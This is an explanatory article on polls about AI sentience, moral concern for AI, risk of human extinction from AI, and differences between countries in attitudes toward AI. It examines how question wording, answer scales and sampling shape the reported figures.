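The form of the question affects people's answers even within one survey wave. In 2021, people were divided between yes, no and not sure on whether AI could ever be sentient, but most rated it likely within 100 years, and most of those who gave a number of years said 20 or fewer. People who would have chosen "not sure" still have to type something when the question asks for a number.

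### Fear and moral concern

According to the Sentience Institute, people have become more worried since 2021 about AI harming them personally, people in the United States and future generations. In the survey's first wave, they were less worried about themselves than about the other two.

Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that more than 82 percent now believe sentient machines will harm humans, up from 69 percent in 2021. The questionnaire doesn't include that statement. The figures most likely belong to "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", which doesn't mention sentience and says only that AI *may* be harmful. People can agree with that while being much less pessimistic. Both surveys used the same statement, so the figures are still comparable, and the 13-point rise is far larger than chance would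 produce.

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI has risen in every wave for which the Sentience Institute gives a figure, from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026. Support also depends on the other questions in the survey. In mid-2023 the institute put the same statement to a separate sample of 1,099 adults, in a survey about AI safety and risk. *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* reports 69 percent support in that sample, 7 points above the main wave of the same year. That gap is as large as the main series' whole rise from 2023 to 2026. The trend is still informative because the main questionnaire has hardly changed, but the level of support partly reflects the surrounding questions.

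People who want the ban don't seem to want it for the AI's sake. In 2021, people who saw AI as a threat were more likely to support this and similar bans, but support had no correlation with concern for how people treat sentient AI. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that in the 2023 safety survey, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less mind in it, trust it less and care less about its treatment.

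That correlation suggests that moral concern may have fallen because people grew more afraid of AI. The timing is consistent with this, since perceived threat had already risen significantly by 2023, when agreement that sentient AI deserves respect had only slipped from 75 to 71 percent. But many other things changed over the same five years. Jacy Reese Anthis, the institute's co-founder, told Gault that AI is no longer science fiction for most people and that they now associate it with "slop", data centers and job loss. "Sentient AI" might have made people think of a film robot in 2021 and of a product they resent in 2026, so they may have been judging different things even though the statement's wording stayed the same.

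The share who think some AI is sentient hardly changed, so people deciding that AI has no experiences can't explain the fall. The statements also concern AI that is sentient, so a respondent could believe that no such AI exists and still agree, without contradiction, that it would deserve respect.

Gault's article also includes the claim that the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it. AIMS can't show this because it never interviews the same person twice. In the 2024 wave, people who interacted with AI more, or read and watched more about it, had more moral concern for it, which is some evidence against the claim.

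### What AI researchers think

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public the same questions in May 2024. The public sample was 825 US adults from Prolific. The 582 researchers had published in leading machine-learning venues and were only 6.2 percent of those who received an invitation. The invitation email didn't mention sentience, so researchers with strong views on it had no special reason to accept.

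The survey defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. An AI that saw colours but never felt good or bad would qualify here, and would not be sentient under the AIMS definition. Some respondents gave the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a given date, and all gave the chance that one never would. These are the medians:

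| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts, and a comparison of their overall timelines found no significant difference, though the public is more inclined to say never. Views also vary widely within each group. Researchers' answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of 34 points, so their average answer is a poor guide to any one researcher's view.

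Other respondents were given a probability and asked for a year. Both groups' median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050. The median estimate in the 2023 AIMS survey was five years, or 2028. The two surveys differed in their definitions, panels and questions. AIMS respondents gave a single number of years with no fixed probability attached, and some may have given the earliest date they found plausible.

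Researchers and the public disagree more about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among researchers, no task on the same list had a majority who thought so. The AIMS trend is flat, so there is no sign so far that the public is crediting AI with experience, even as AI takes on such work. People may be dropping the idea that the work needs experience, or they may not accept that AI really does the work.

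Dreksler and colleagues also found much less support for a ban than AIMS does. In their survey, 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. In an AIMS survey on Prolific later that year, 57 percent supported a ban. Part of the gap comes from the answer scales, because Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, while in AIMS everyone with an opinion has to take a side. Among the people who took a side in Dreksler's survey, 43 percent supported a government ban, still 14 points lower than in AIMS. The wording may explain the rest. The AIMS question mentions a "global ban" without saying who would impose it, and "sentience in robots/AIs" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience".

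Another statement in Dreksler's survey was that developers should never choose to build such systems. 41 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed, so 57 percent of those who took a side agreed, the same figure as in AIMS. More Americans oppose building sentient AI than want their government to forbid it.

### Why the totals differ

In headlines, the share of the public that believes in conscious AI ranges from a small minority to a majority. Much of that range could appear even if every survey had sampled the same population and its beliefs had not changed.

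The AIMS survey and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues needn't conflict, though their definitions differ. In 2024, 11 percent of the AIMS Prolific sample answered yes to its question, 64 percent no and 25 percent not sure. If they had been asked for a probability instead, and the yes group had said 70 percent, the no group 5 percent and the unsure group 20 percent, the median would have been 5 percent and the mean 16 percent. These three probabilities are made up, but they give the same median and mean that Dreksler and colleagues got from the public for AI in 2024. Everyone in this example, including those who answered no, would also have seen some chance of AI having experiences.

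In an older survey, published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) summarises the well-known result as a majority being willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. That majority includes everyone who answered above the lowest point on a graded scale, which a person could do while being nearly certain that ChatGPT has no experiences. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", which goes well beyond the finding.

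Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. If use caused this belief, the large growth in use since 2023 should have raised the AIMS figures, but respondents came to attribute less feeling to AI. People who are inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may talk to it more. Alternatively, use may strengthen the belief, but something else, such as resentment of AI, may have cancelled out the effect.

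The share of people who say AI is sentient also depends on which AI the question asks about. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 20 percent thought some AI was sentient, but only 10 percent thought ChatGPT was. People asked about *any* AI can say yes with different systems in mind, including secret military systems and robots they saw in a video, so that question will always get at least as many yeses as a question about one product.

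Answers differ again when people are asked about their own chatbots. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compares users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Replika users gave their chatbot an average sentience rating of 5.43, and ChatGPT users gave theirs 2.14, a gap of about one standard deviation. The two groups' ratings of moral agency (whether the chatbot can act rightly or wrongly) didn't differ significantly, so Replika users weren't simply rating everything higher. But they had chosen an app that sells companionship, so their answers reveal little about the general public. Calling one's own companion sentient may also mean something different from calling AI in general sentient. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically studied what states of mind such statements express.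 Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may believe it literally, or may be describing what talking to it is like.

### What convinces people

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs online discussions and polls called Global Dialogues, with participants from more than 70 countries. It reports that 36.3 percent of them have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two experiences, and the first is much easier to have, since a chatbot that correctly recognises that a user is upset has understood their emotions in an everyday sense. The 36.3 percent therefore can't be compared with the 17 percent in AIMS. It also includes momentary impressions that people may have soon dismissed.

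CIP also asked 1,024 participants which behaviours would be convincing signs of consciousness in an AI. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reports that 58.3 percent found spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity at least somewhat convincing. The figure was 54.3 percent for learning and adapting over time, and 49.5 percent for an AI talking about its own goals or motives. Only 36.5 percent found statements of empathy convincing, perhaps because people assume that a company programmed the AI to make them.

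Emotion seems to matter more when people judge actual dialogue. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking did more than knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* likewise cites evidence that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past strengthen this impression. People may not recognize what influences their judgments. In the earlier survey, the same cue also made some respondents more likely to see consciousness and others less likely, a difference that the average hides.

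Some CIP participants had felt that an AI was conscious or understood them. When they described what it did, the most common answers included gradually changing its tone and giving feedback that matched what they expected. These are signs that a system responds well to its user, which commercial chatbots are built to do.

The organisation also found large cultural differences. Between 93 and 100 percent of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that AI is a machine without consciousness, compared with 19 to 22 percent in southern Europe. The direction of this gap may well be right, but its size is less certain. The survey had about a thousand respondents from over 70 countries, so a regional group may contain only a few dozen people, and a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

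### Whether a yes is a mistake

Most experts think that today's AI is not conscious, and some say so without qualification. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". His *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) argues against training models to think otherwise. Anthropic says in its published guidelines for Claude, which Suleyman criticises, that it is not sure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Both companies sell AI and have commercial reasons to care how the public sees it.

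Academics disagree mainly about whether future AI could be sentient. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that today's language models are sentient but thinks later AI might be. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) agrees with Birch about today's models but rejects Birch's three reasons for taking the future possibility seriously. One of those reasons relies on the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, and Crane objects that this assumes what is in dispute.

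Most experts disagree with the 17 percent who say yes, and more would side with the 45 percent who said no in 2024. But without an agreed test for experience, nobody can show that either group is wrong. "Not sure" is a reasonable answer to a question that specialists haven't settled, although many of the 38 percent who chose it may never have thought about it.

People's reasons are easier to assess than their conclusions. If someone says AI is sentient because a chatbot told them it was sad, the reason is poor, since a system trained on human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it feels anything. The yes/no question in AIMS doesn't distinguish that person from someone who gave the same answer after studying theories of consciousness.

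## Polls on whether AI could cause human extinction

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans alarmed about AI wiping out humanity ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The lowest and highest figures are less than four months apart, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in one summer. Most of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they, or journalists covering the polls, added together.

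### Four ways of asking

The table compares three polls from 2026 with one that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. The figures for the Yahoo poll come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the rest come from Quinnipiac University Poll, The Express Tribune and Jain.

| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released September 30, 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
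| Public First for Politico, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

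The questions get stricter from top to bottom. Quinnipiac's question contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially". Anyone who hasn't ruled out extinction can agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival, so the answer depends mostly on how uneasy a person feels about AI.

Quinnipiac's previous AI poll supports this reading. In March, 80 percent of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). That is only 7 points more than the share who were concerned about human survival in September, although general concern also includes issues such as jobs and privacy. In the same March poll, 70 percent thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Hardly anyone can believe that extinction is more likely than job losses,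 but the extinction question got the higher figure because it asked about concern rather than likelihood.

People seem to report less concern when the question is worded more bluntly. In September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless nearly all moderates were also concerned, the overall share was well below Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

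The Yahoo and Argument polls are harder to reconcile, because both measured what people thought was likely. They differ by 26 points, and chance would account for about 3. One poll covered all adults and the other only registered voters, but that can't explain much of the difference either. The phrase "destroy humanity" may matter more. Extinction means that everyone is dead, but someone who says AI will destroy humanity could mean that it will ruin what is good about human life. Yahoo's total also includes "somewhat likely", which a person might choose for anything they can picture happening.

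Two events may have raised the September figures. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Both events were still in the news when Public First began interviewing on September 13, whereas The Argument had finished its poll in early June. But Yahoo's 53 percent dates from eleven months before these events, so high figures don't depend on such news.

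### Which answers go into the total

Politico's poll shows most clearly how individual answers add up to a total, because the press reported the whole response scale. The Express Tribune gives the top three answers, and *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), gives the rest.

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share | Running total |
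|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | 85% |
| No answer | 15% | 100% |

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a matching figure for the bottom of the scale, where 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

An editor could truthfully write that 17, 37, 63 or 78 percent of Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. Most editors chose 63, which The Express Tribune rounds up to "about two-thirds". Public First asked how big the risk was, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes the answers as fear, and Landymore's title describes them as terror. People can see a risk without being terrified of it, as many who live near a river would call their risk of flooding moderate.

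"Moderate" and "significant" also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. People often judge a risk by how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A surgeon might call a 2 percent chance of death significant, and by that standard a 2 percent chance of human extinction is enormous. Some of the 63 percent may therefore think extinction is very unlikely.

In Landymore's summary, 17 percent of respondents are almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out. Read literally, this means they are almost certain that extinction is possible, a claim many AI researchers would accept. Most people who picked the top answer probably meant something stronger, but the 17 percent isn't an exact count of people who expect to see humanity destroyed.

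In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all, which leaves about 2 percent who gave no answer, compared with 15 percent in Politico's poll. Among people who did answer, 74 percent were at least somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 74 percent saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's. The exact match is a coincidence, since the scales measure different things, but the ten-point gap between the two headline figures could come entirely from how the pollsters handled people without an opinion. The strongest answers remain far apart, at 39 and 20 percent of those who answered, because it is much easier to be very concerned than almost certain.

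The choice of cut-off also affects comparisons between groups. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. But Landymore reports that the "almost certain" answer was evenly split between the two groups. The partisan difference is therefore in the middle of the scale, and counting only the top answer would miss it.

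### Autonomous AI and human misuse

People who worry about human survival may be picturing an AI that escapes control, or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Neither Quinnipiac's main question nor Politico's distinguishes the two, so Quinnipiac added a forced-choice question on whether respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans and 33 percent about autonomous agents. Twelve percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

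Although 73 percent of American adults were concerned about human survival, only 33 percent chose autonomous agents as the greater danger, so at least 40 percent were concerned but did not choose such agents. Campaigners who cite the 73 percent as public support for the idea that AI will turn on its makers are counting people who may have had a different danger in mind.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, comments that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The result is a bit weaker than that, because a forced choice measures how many people lean each way, not how strongly. Someone who is terrified of both dangers but finds misuse slightly worse counts the same as someone who fears only misuse. The question was also about "harm to humanity", which could fall far short of extinction.

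CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before Quinnipiac's results, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 33 percent, because people can worry about autonomous AI and still worry more about misuse. The CBS result is not evidence that most people fear extinction, because respondents could be worried about lesser harms, such as an AI wrongly cutting off someone's electricity.

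### Whether the industry means its warnings

Many of the best-known warnings about extinction come from the people building AI, and some critics dismiss them as advertising meant to make the technology seem powerful. In Politico's poll of Americans, about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone believe what they say, and 26 percent thought such statements were marketing.

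Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the question was about sincerity. People can think an executive is sincere but wrong, or suspect a sales pitch and still see a serious risk for other reasons.

People can believe that AI company leaders are sincere about the danger and still distrust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. In a CBS News poll in May, 78 percent said that AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power. Someone who believes that a company's leaders expect their product to endanger everyone, and are building it anyway, has a good reason not to trust them.

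### Asking for a probability

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. Soon afterwards, on June 2 and 3, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans on Prolific. It asked whether they agreed with the statement and how likely they thought extinction was, with the likelihood given as a number instead of in words such as "moderate" and "likely".

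The sample was 2,407 adult volunteers who passed attention checks. To estimate the views of all US adults, Rethink Priorities modeled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It used the model to predict the answers of people with each combination of those traits, then weighted each prediction by that combination's share of US adults. Alternative weights that included how often people use the internet made little difference.

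By this estimate, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The same respondents also said whether they supported or opposed it, with the two questions in random order, and 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it. More people were neutral about supporting it (18 percent) than about agreeing with it (12 percent). People aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical, but a majority of them were still in favour.

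People can agree with the statement without expecting extinction. Most people want governments to guard against nuclear war even though they don't expect one, and a 1 percent chance of everyone dying would be reason enough to make prevention a priority.

Respondents to the numerical question estimated the likelihood, in percent, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. An estimated 13 percent of adults would answer exactly zero. A newspaper could report the mean, the median or the most common answer as what the typical American thinks, even though the mean is about 26 times the most common answer.

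The figures differ so much because the answers cluster near zero, with a long tail towards 100. The most common answer was 1 percent, but the half of adults who gave the highest answers must have put the chance of extinction this century at an average of at least about 41 percent. This follows from the overall mean of 26 percent, which is the average of the means of the lower and upper halves. Nobody in the lower half gave more than 15 percent, and about a quarter of that half (13 percent of all adults) gave zero, so its mean can't have been above about 11 percent.

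The mean and median don't show how many people think extinction is more likely than not. The same figures could result whether almost everyone in the upper half answered between 40 and 50 percent or nearly all of them answered above 50. Rethink Priorities warns that the mean may be misleading and recommends showing the whole distribution.

### How well people use small probabilities

The percentages in these polls may not mean what they appear to. Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not understand well what different percentages imply, and that the form of the question could easily sway their answers.

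People who answer 50 percent because they are unsure raise the mean, and mistakenly low answers can't offset theirs because a probability can't go below zero. If everyone in a sample believes the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, but one person in ten enters 50 percent, the mean is about 5 percent, fifty times what anyone believes. The median stays at 0.1 percent, so it is the better summary when some answers are careless.

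A careless minority can't explain Rethink Priorities' median, however. Half the public gave 15 percent or more, so the median could be badly inflated only if the error were widespread, which it may have been. The whole poll was about a statement that puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and reading it may have raised people's estimates. In Rethink Priorities' first survey that April, which offered words instead of numbers, an estimated 66 percent of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinions were roughly the same in June, many people who would choose those words must also have given a probability of 15 percent or more, which is too high to fit that description.

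The workers Hartley and colleagues surveyed also put their chances of losing their jobs to AI far above the rate of reported losses. People have less experience of extinction than of job loss, so there is little reason to expect their answers about it to be better calibrated.

Rethink Priorities suggests interpreting people's estimates of extinction from AI by also asking them about other causes of extinction. If people gave 15 percent for both AI and an asteroid impact, the AI figure would mean little more than "it could happen". If they gave 15 percent for AI and 1 percent for asteroids, the ranking would be informative even if both numbers were too high.

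The choice of sample probably had the opposite effect. Prolific respondents saw AI as less of a threat than the Sentience Institute's better-balanced sample did, and a model based on traits such as education and party may not correct for that. Rethink Priorities' estimates could therefore be somewhat too low.

Specialists' estimates also vary widely. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of 2 to 3 percent from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, and more than 90 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. It also cites a survey of AI researchers with a median of around 5 to 10 percent. The public's median of 15 percent was higher than the researchers' but well within the range of specialists' estimates, which is too wide to show that the public's figure is wrong.

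### Expecting extinction and not ruling it out

Few Americans rule out extinction. In Politico's poll, 7 percent saw no risk, and in Quinnipiac's, 11 percent weren't concerned at all. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 13 percent would give extinction a probability of zero. The questions differ, since a person can believe there is a risk without being concerned about it, but in all three polls about one adult in ten dismissed the possibility.

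The share who think extinction is more likely than not is harder to establish. In Politico's poll, most of the 17 percent who answered "almost certain" presumably think so, and some of the 20 percent who saw a significant risk may too. People who called the risk moderate or small probably don't. That gives a range of 17 to 37 percent, with The Argument's 27 percent in the middle.

Yahoo's 53 percent is the only one of these results that would mean a majority expects the end of humanity. It deserves less weight than the others because the outcome in the question was vague, and some respondents were probably just agreeing that AI will have large effects. About a quarter of adults is a better estimate, though it could easily be too high, because careless answers in online polls inflate the count for any unusual opinion.

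If about a quarter of American adults expect AI to cause human extinction, a tenth rule it out and 15 percent have no answer, the remaining half or so think that it could happen but probably won't. Pollsters count most of this group as alarmed when they ask about concern or "at least a moderate risk", but not when they ask what is likely, so the headline figure changes with the wording.

Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction may not see it as urgent. Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100, but Politico's question, as The Express Tribune describes it, was about AI "eventually" destroying humanity. Someone could think that almost certain over a thousand years without fearing for their grandchildren. In Rethink Priorities' poll, an estimated 68 percent of adults worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. In the Yahoo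 poll where 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85 percent of the people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Extinction also rarely comes up unless a pollster mentions it. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters described their reaction to AI in their own words. Ten percent said that they were afraid or that AI was dangerous, and 1 percent mentioned fears from science fiction. An open question picks up only what comes to mind first, so it misses people who would call extinction likely if asked.

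## How views differ between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, so US results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Australians, Canadians, Italians and Greeks are about as worried, while Israelis, Indians and South Koreans are much less so. In poorer countries, results depend heavily on the survey method, because online polls tend to show more enthusiasm than face-to-face interviews.

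### The main international surveys

Three surveys from 2025 offer the most detail. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, and Stanford HAI reproduces many of the 2025 results.

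| Survey | Countries | People interviewed | Method | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne/KPMG | 47 | 48,340 | Online | November 2024–January 2025 |
| Pew | 25 | 28,333 outside the US, plus US surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 | Telephone (13 countries), face to face (10), probability panels (US and Australia) | January–June 2025 |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 30 | 23,216 | Mostly online | March 21–April 4, 2025 |

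Outside the US, Pew interviewed about 1,180 people per country on average, and Ipsos about 770, so a gap of less than 5 points between two countries could easily be due to chance. Figures for "the world" are averages or medians that weight every country equally, so Singapore counts as much as India in the Ipsos average.

In 2026 Ipsos surveyed 32 countries, while Pew and another US polling organisation, Gallup, surveyed 37 each.

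### Concern and excitement

Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It asks the same question in its US surveys, so the results for the UK, India and the nine EU countries can be compared directly with the American ones. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited.

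| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
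| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Countries with low concern about AI are rarely enthusiastic about it. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, and most South Koreans felt both equally. In India, a quarter of adults gave no answer, and those who did answer leaned slightly towards concern. Levels of concern also vary within Europe, with Italy and Germany 21 points apart.

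The US figure has hardly changed since. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published results within a week of each other that seem to conflict. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) stresses pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) finds that optimism outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. In 25 of them, most of the adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

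Those headlines are compatible, because someone can expect AI to save them time and also put other people out of work. Ipsos found a similar split in 2025. On average, 56 percent thought AI would help them get things done in less time, but Stanford HAI reports that people were less sure it would help their country's economy or job market.

Gallup's result is harder to reconcile with Pew's 2025 survey, in which people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned in 23 of 25 countries. Pew's middle option, feeling both equally, may explain the difference. In a country with Pew's median results, 42 percent would choose it. If everyone had to call their feelings positive or negative, about 71 percent of that group would have to choose "positive" for positive answers to outnumber negative ones. That share is high but plausible if ambivalent people find AI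 useful themselves and worry mainly about its wider effects.

### Perceived benefits, and the case of China

In 2025, an average of 59 percent of people surveyed by Ipsos agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In the Melbourne study, 83 percent expected a wide range of benefits from AI, but only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes the rest as "unwilling", although some of them may be undecided. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 30 percent of respondents in Australia said the benefits outweigh the risks, the lowest share among the 47 countries.

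Pew didn't survey China in 2025, so the best comparison with the US comes from Ipsos, which puts the same statements to people in both countries. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI of any country, and fewer than half of them said it made them nervous. In China, 78 percent expected AI to save them time. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. A year later, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again found people in Asia and Latin America more positive than people in Europe and North America.

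### Why poorer countries can look so enthusiastic

Indonesia ranks near the top for excitement in Ipsos' survey, but in Pew's survey only 14 percent of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, slightly below the median across countries. Latin America is one of the optimistic regions in Ipsos' survey, but Brazil was the fourth most concerned country in Pew's.

Results differ between countries partly because surveys reach different kinds of people. Pew interviewed Indonesians and Brazilians face to face, which reaches people who are not online. Online panels in poorer countries leave out much of the population, and their members are more urban and more educated than average. Stanford HAI makes this point about the Melbourne study's Nigerian sample.

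The effect can be large, as in India. In the Melbourne study, more than 80 percent of Indian employees said they regularly used AI at work. In Pew's survey, carried out at most a few months later, only 46 percent of Indian adults said they had heard or read anything about AI. Both figures may be accurate, but the first covers only employees with internet access, who are a small part of the Indian population.

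Gillespie and colleagues note that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, which makes it less likely that young graduates account for the whole pattern. But people who join online panels can differ from other people of the same age and education, as they did in the Sentience Institute's comparison of two American samples.

The form of the question matters too. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and its 2026 survey found that many people feel both. An Indonesian with mixed feelings would count as excited in the Ipsos survey but fall into Pew's middle category. About 63 percent of Indonesians told Pew they were at least as excited as concerned, which is closer to the Ipsos result than the 14 percent figure is.

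Ipsos also asks people whether they agree with statements, and some people tend to agree regardless of the content. This tendency, called acquiescence, may be stronger in some countries than in others. It can't explain the regional pattern alone, because it would make people in Asia more likely to say both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous, whereas China and Indonesia combine high excitement with below-average nervousness. It could still exaggerate the excitement and hide some of the difference in nervousness.

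Translation also makes comparisons between countries less certain. The English word "concerned" covers anything from mild unease to alarm. A French translator has to choose between *préoccupé*, which is closer to "preoccupied", and *inquiet*, which is closer to "anxious". "Risk" can be translated with a word closer to "danger". These choices could move a country's result by several points, but they wouldn't affect comparisons within a country, such as the gap between old and young. Translation can't explain why Americans are 11 points more concerned than Britons.

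Survey method might explain some of that gap. People tend to give more negative answers online than to an interviewer, and the US and Australia, two of Pew's three most concerned countries, were the only ones where it surveyed people mostly online. But Italians and Canadians answered by phone and were nearly as concerned, so the method can't explain most of the American result.

### Trust in one's own government to regulate AI

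In early 2025, Pew asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and Ipsos asked whether they trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. Overall trust was almost identical, with a median of 55 percent in Pew's survey and an average of 54 percent in Ipsos's, but the results for individual countries differed between the surveys.

| | Pew | Ipsos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
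| Canada | 64% | 40% | −24 |
| India | 89% | 65% | −24 |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% | −23 |
| Germany | 70% | 49% | −21 |
| United States | 44% | 31% | −13 |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% | +2 |
| Italy | 37% | 50% | +13 |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% | +17 |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% | +28 |

Across the 21 countries that both Ipsos and Pew surveyed, the correlation between their results is only about 0.3 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so ranking countries by trust is risky. Stanford HAI highlights the US as the country with the least trust in its own government to regulate AI. That is true in the Ipsos data, but in Pew's survey, people in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan had less trust in their governments than Americans did.

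Some of the differences probably come from the wording, since an American or Canadian who dislikes the current government may still trust the country's courts and regulators. Wording can't explain the difference in Argentina, where people were far more trusting when asked about the government. That difference may come from the samples, because Pew interviewed a cross-section of Argentine adults at home while Ipsos reached a narrower group online.

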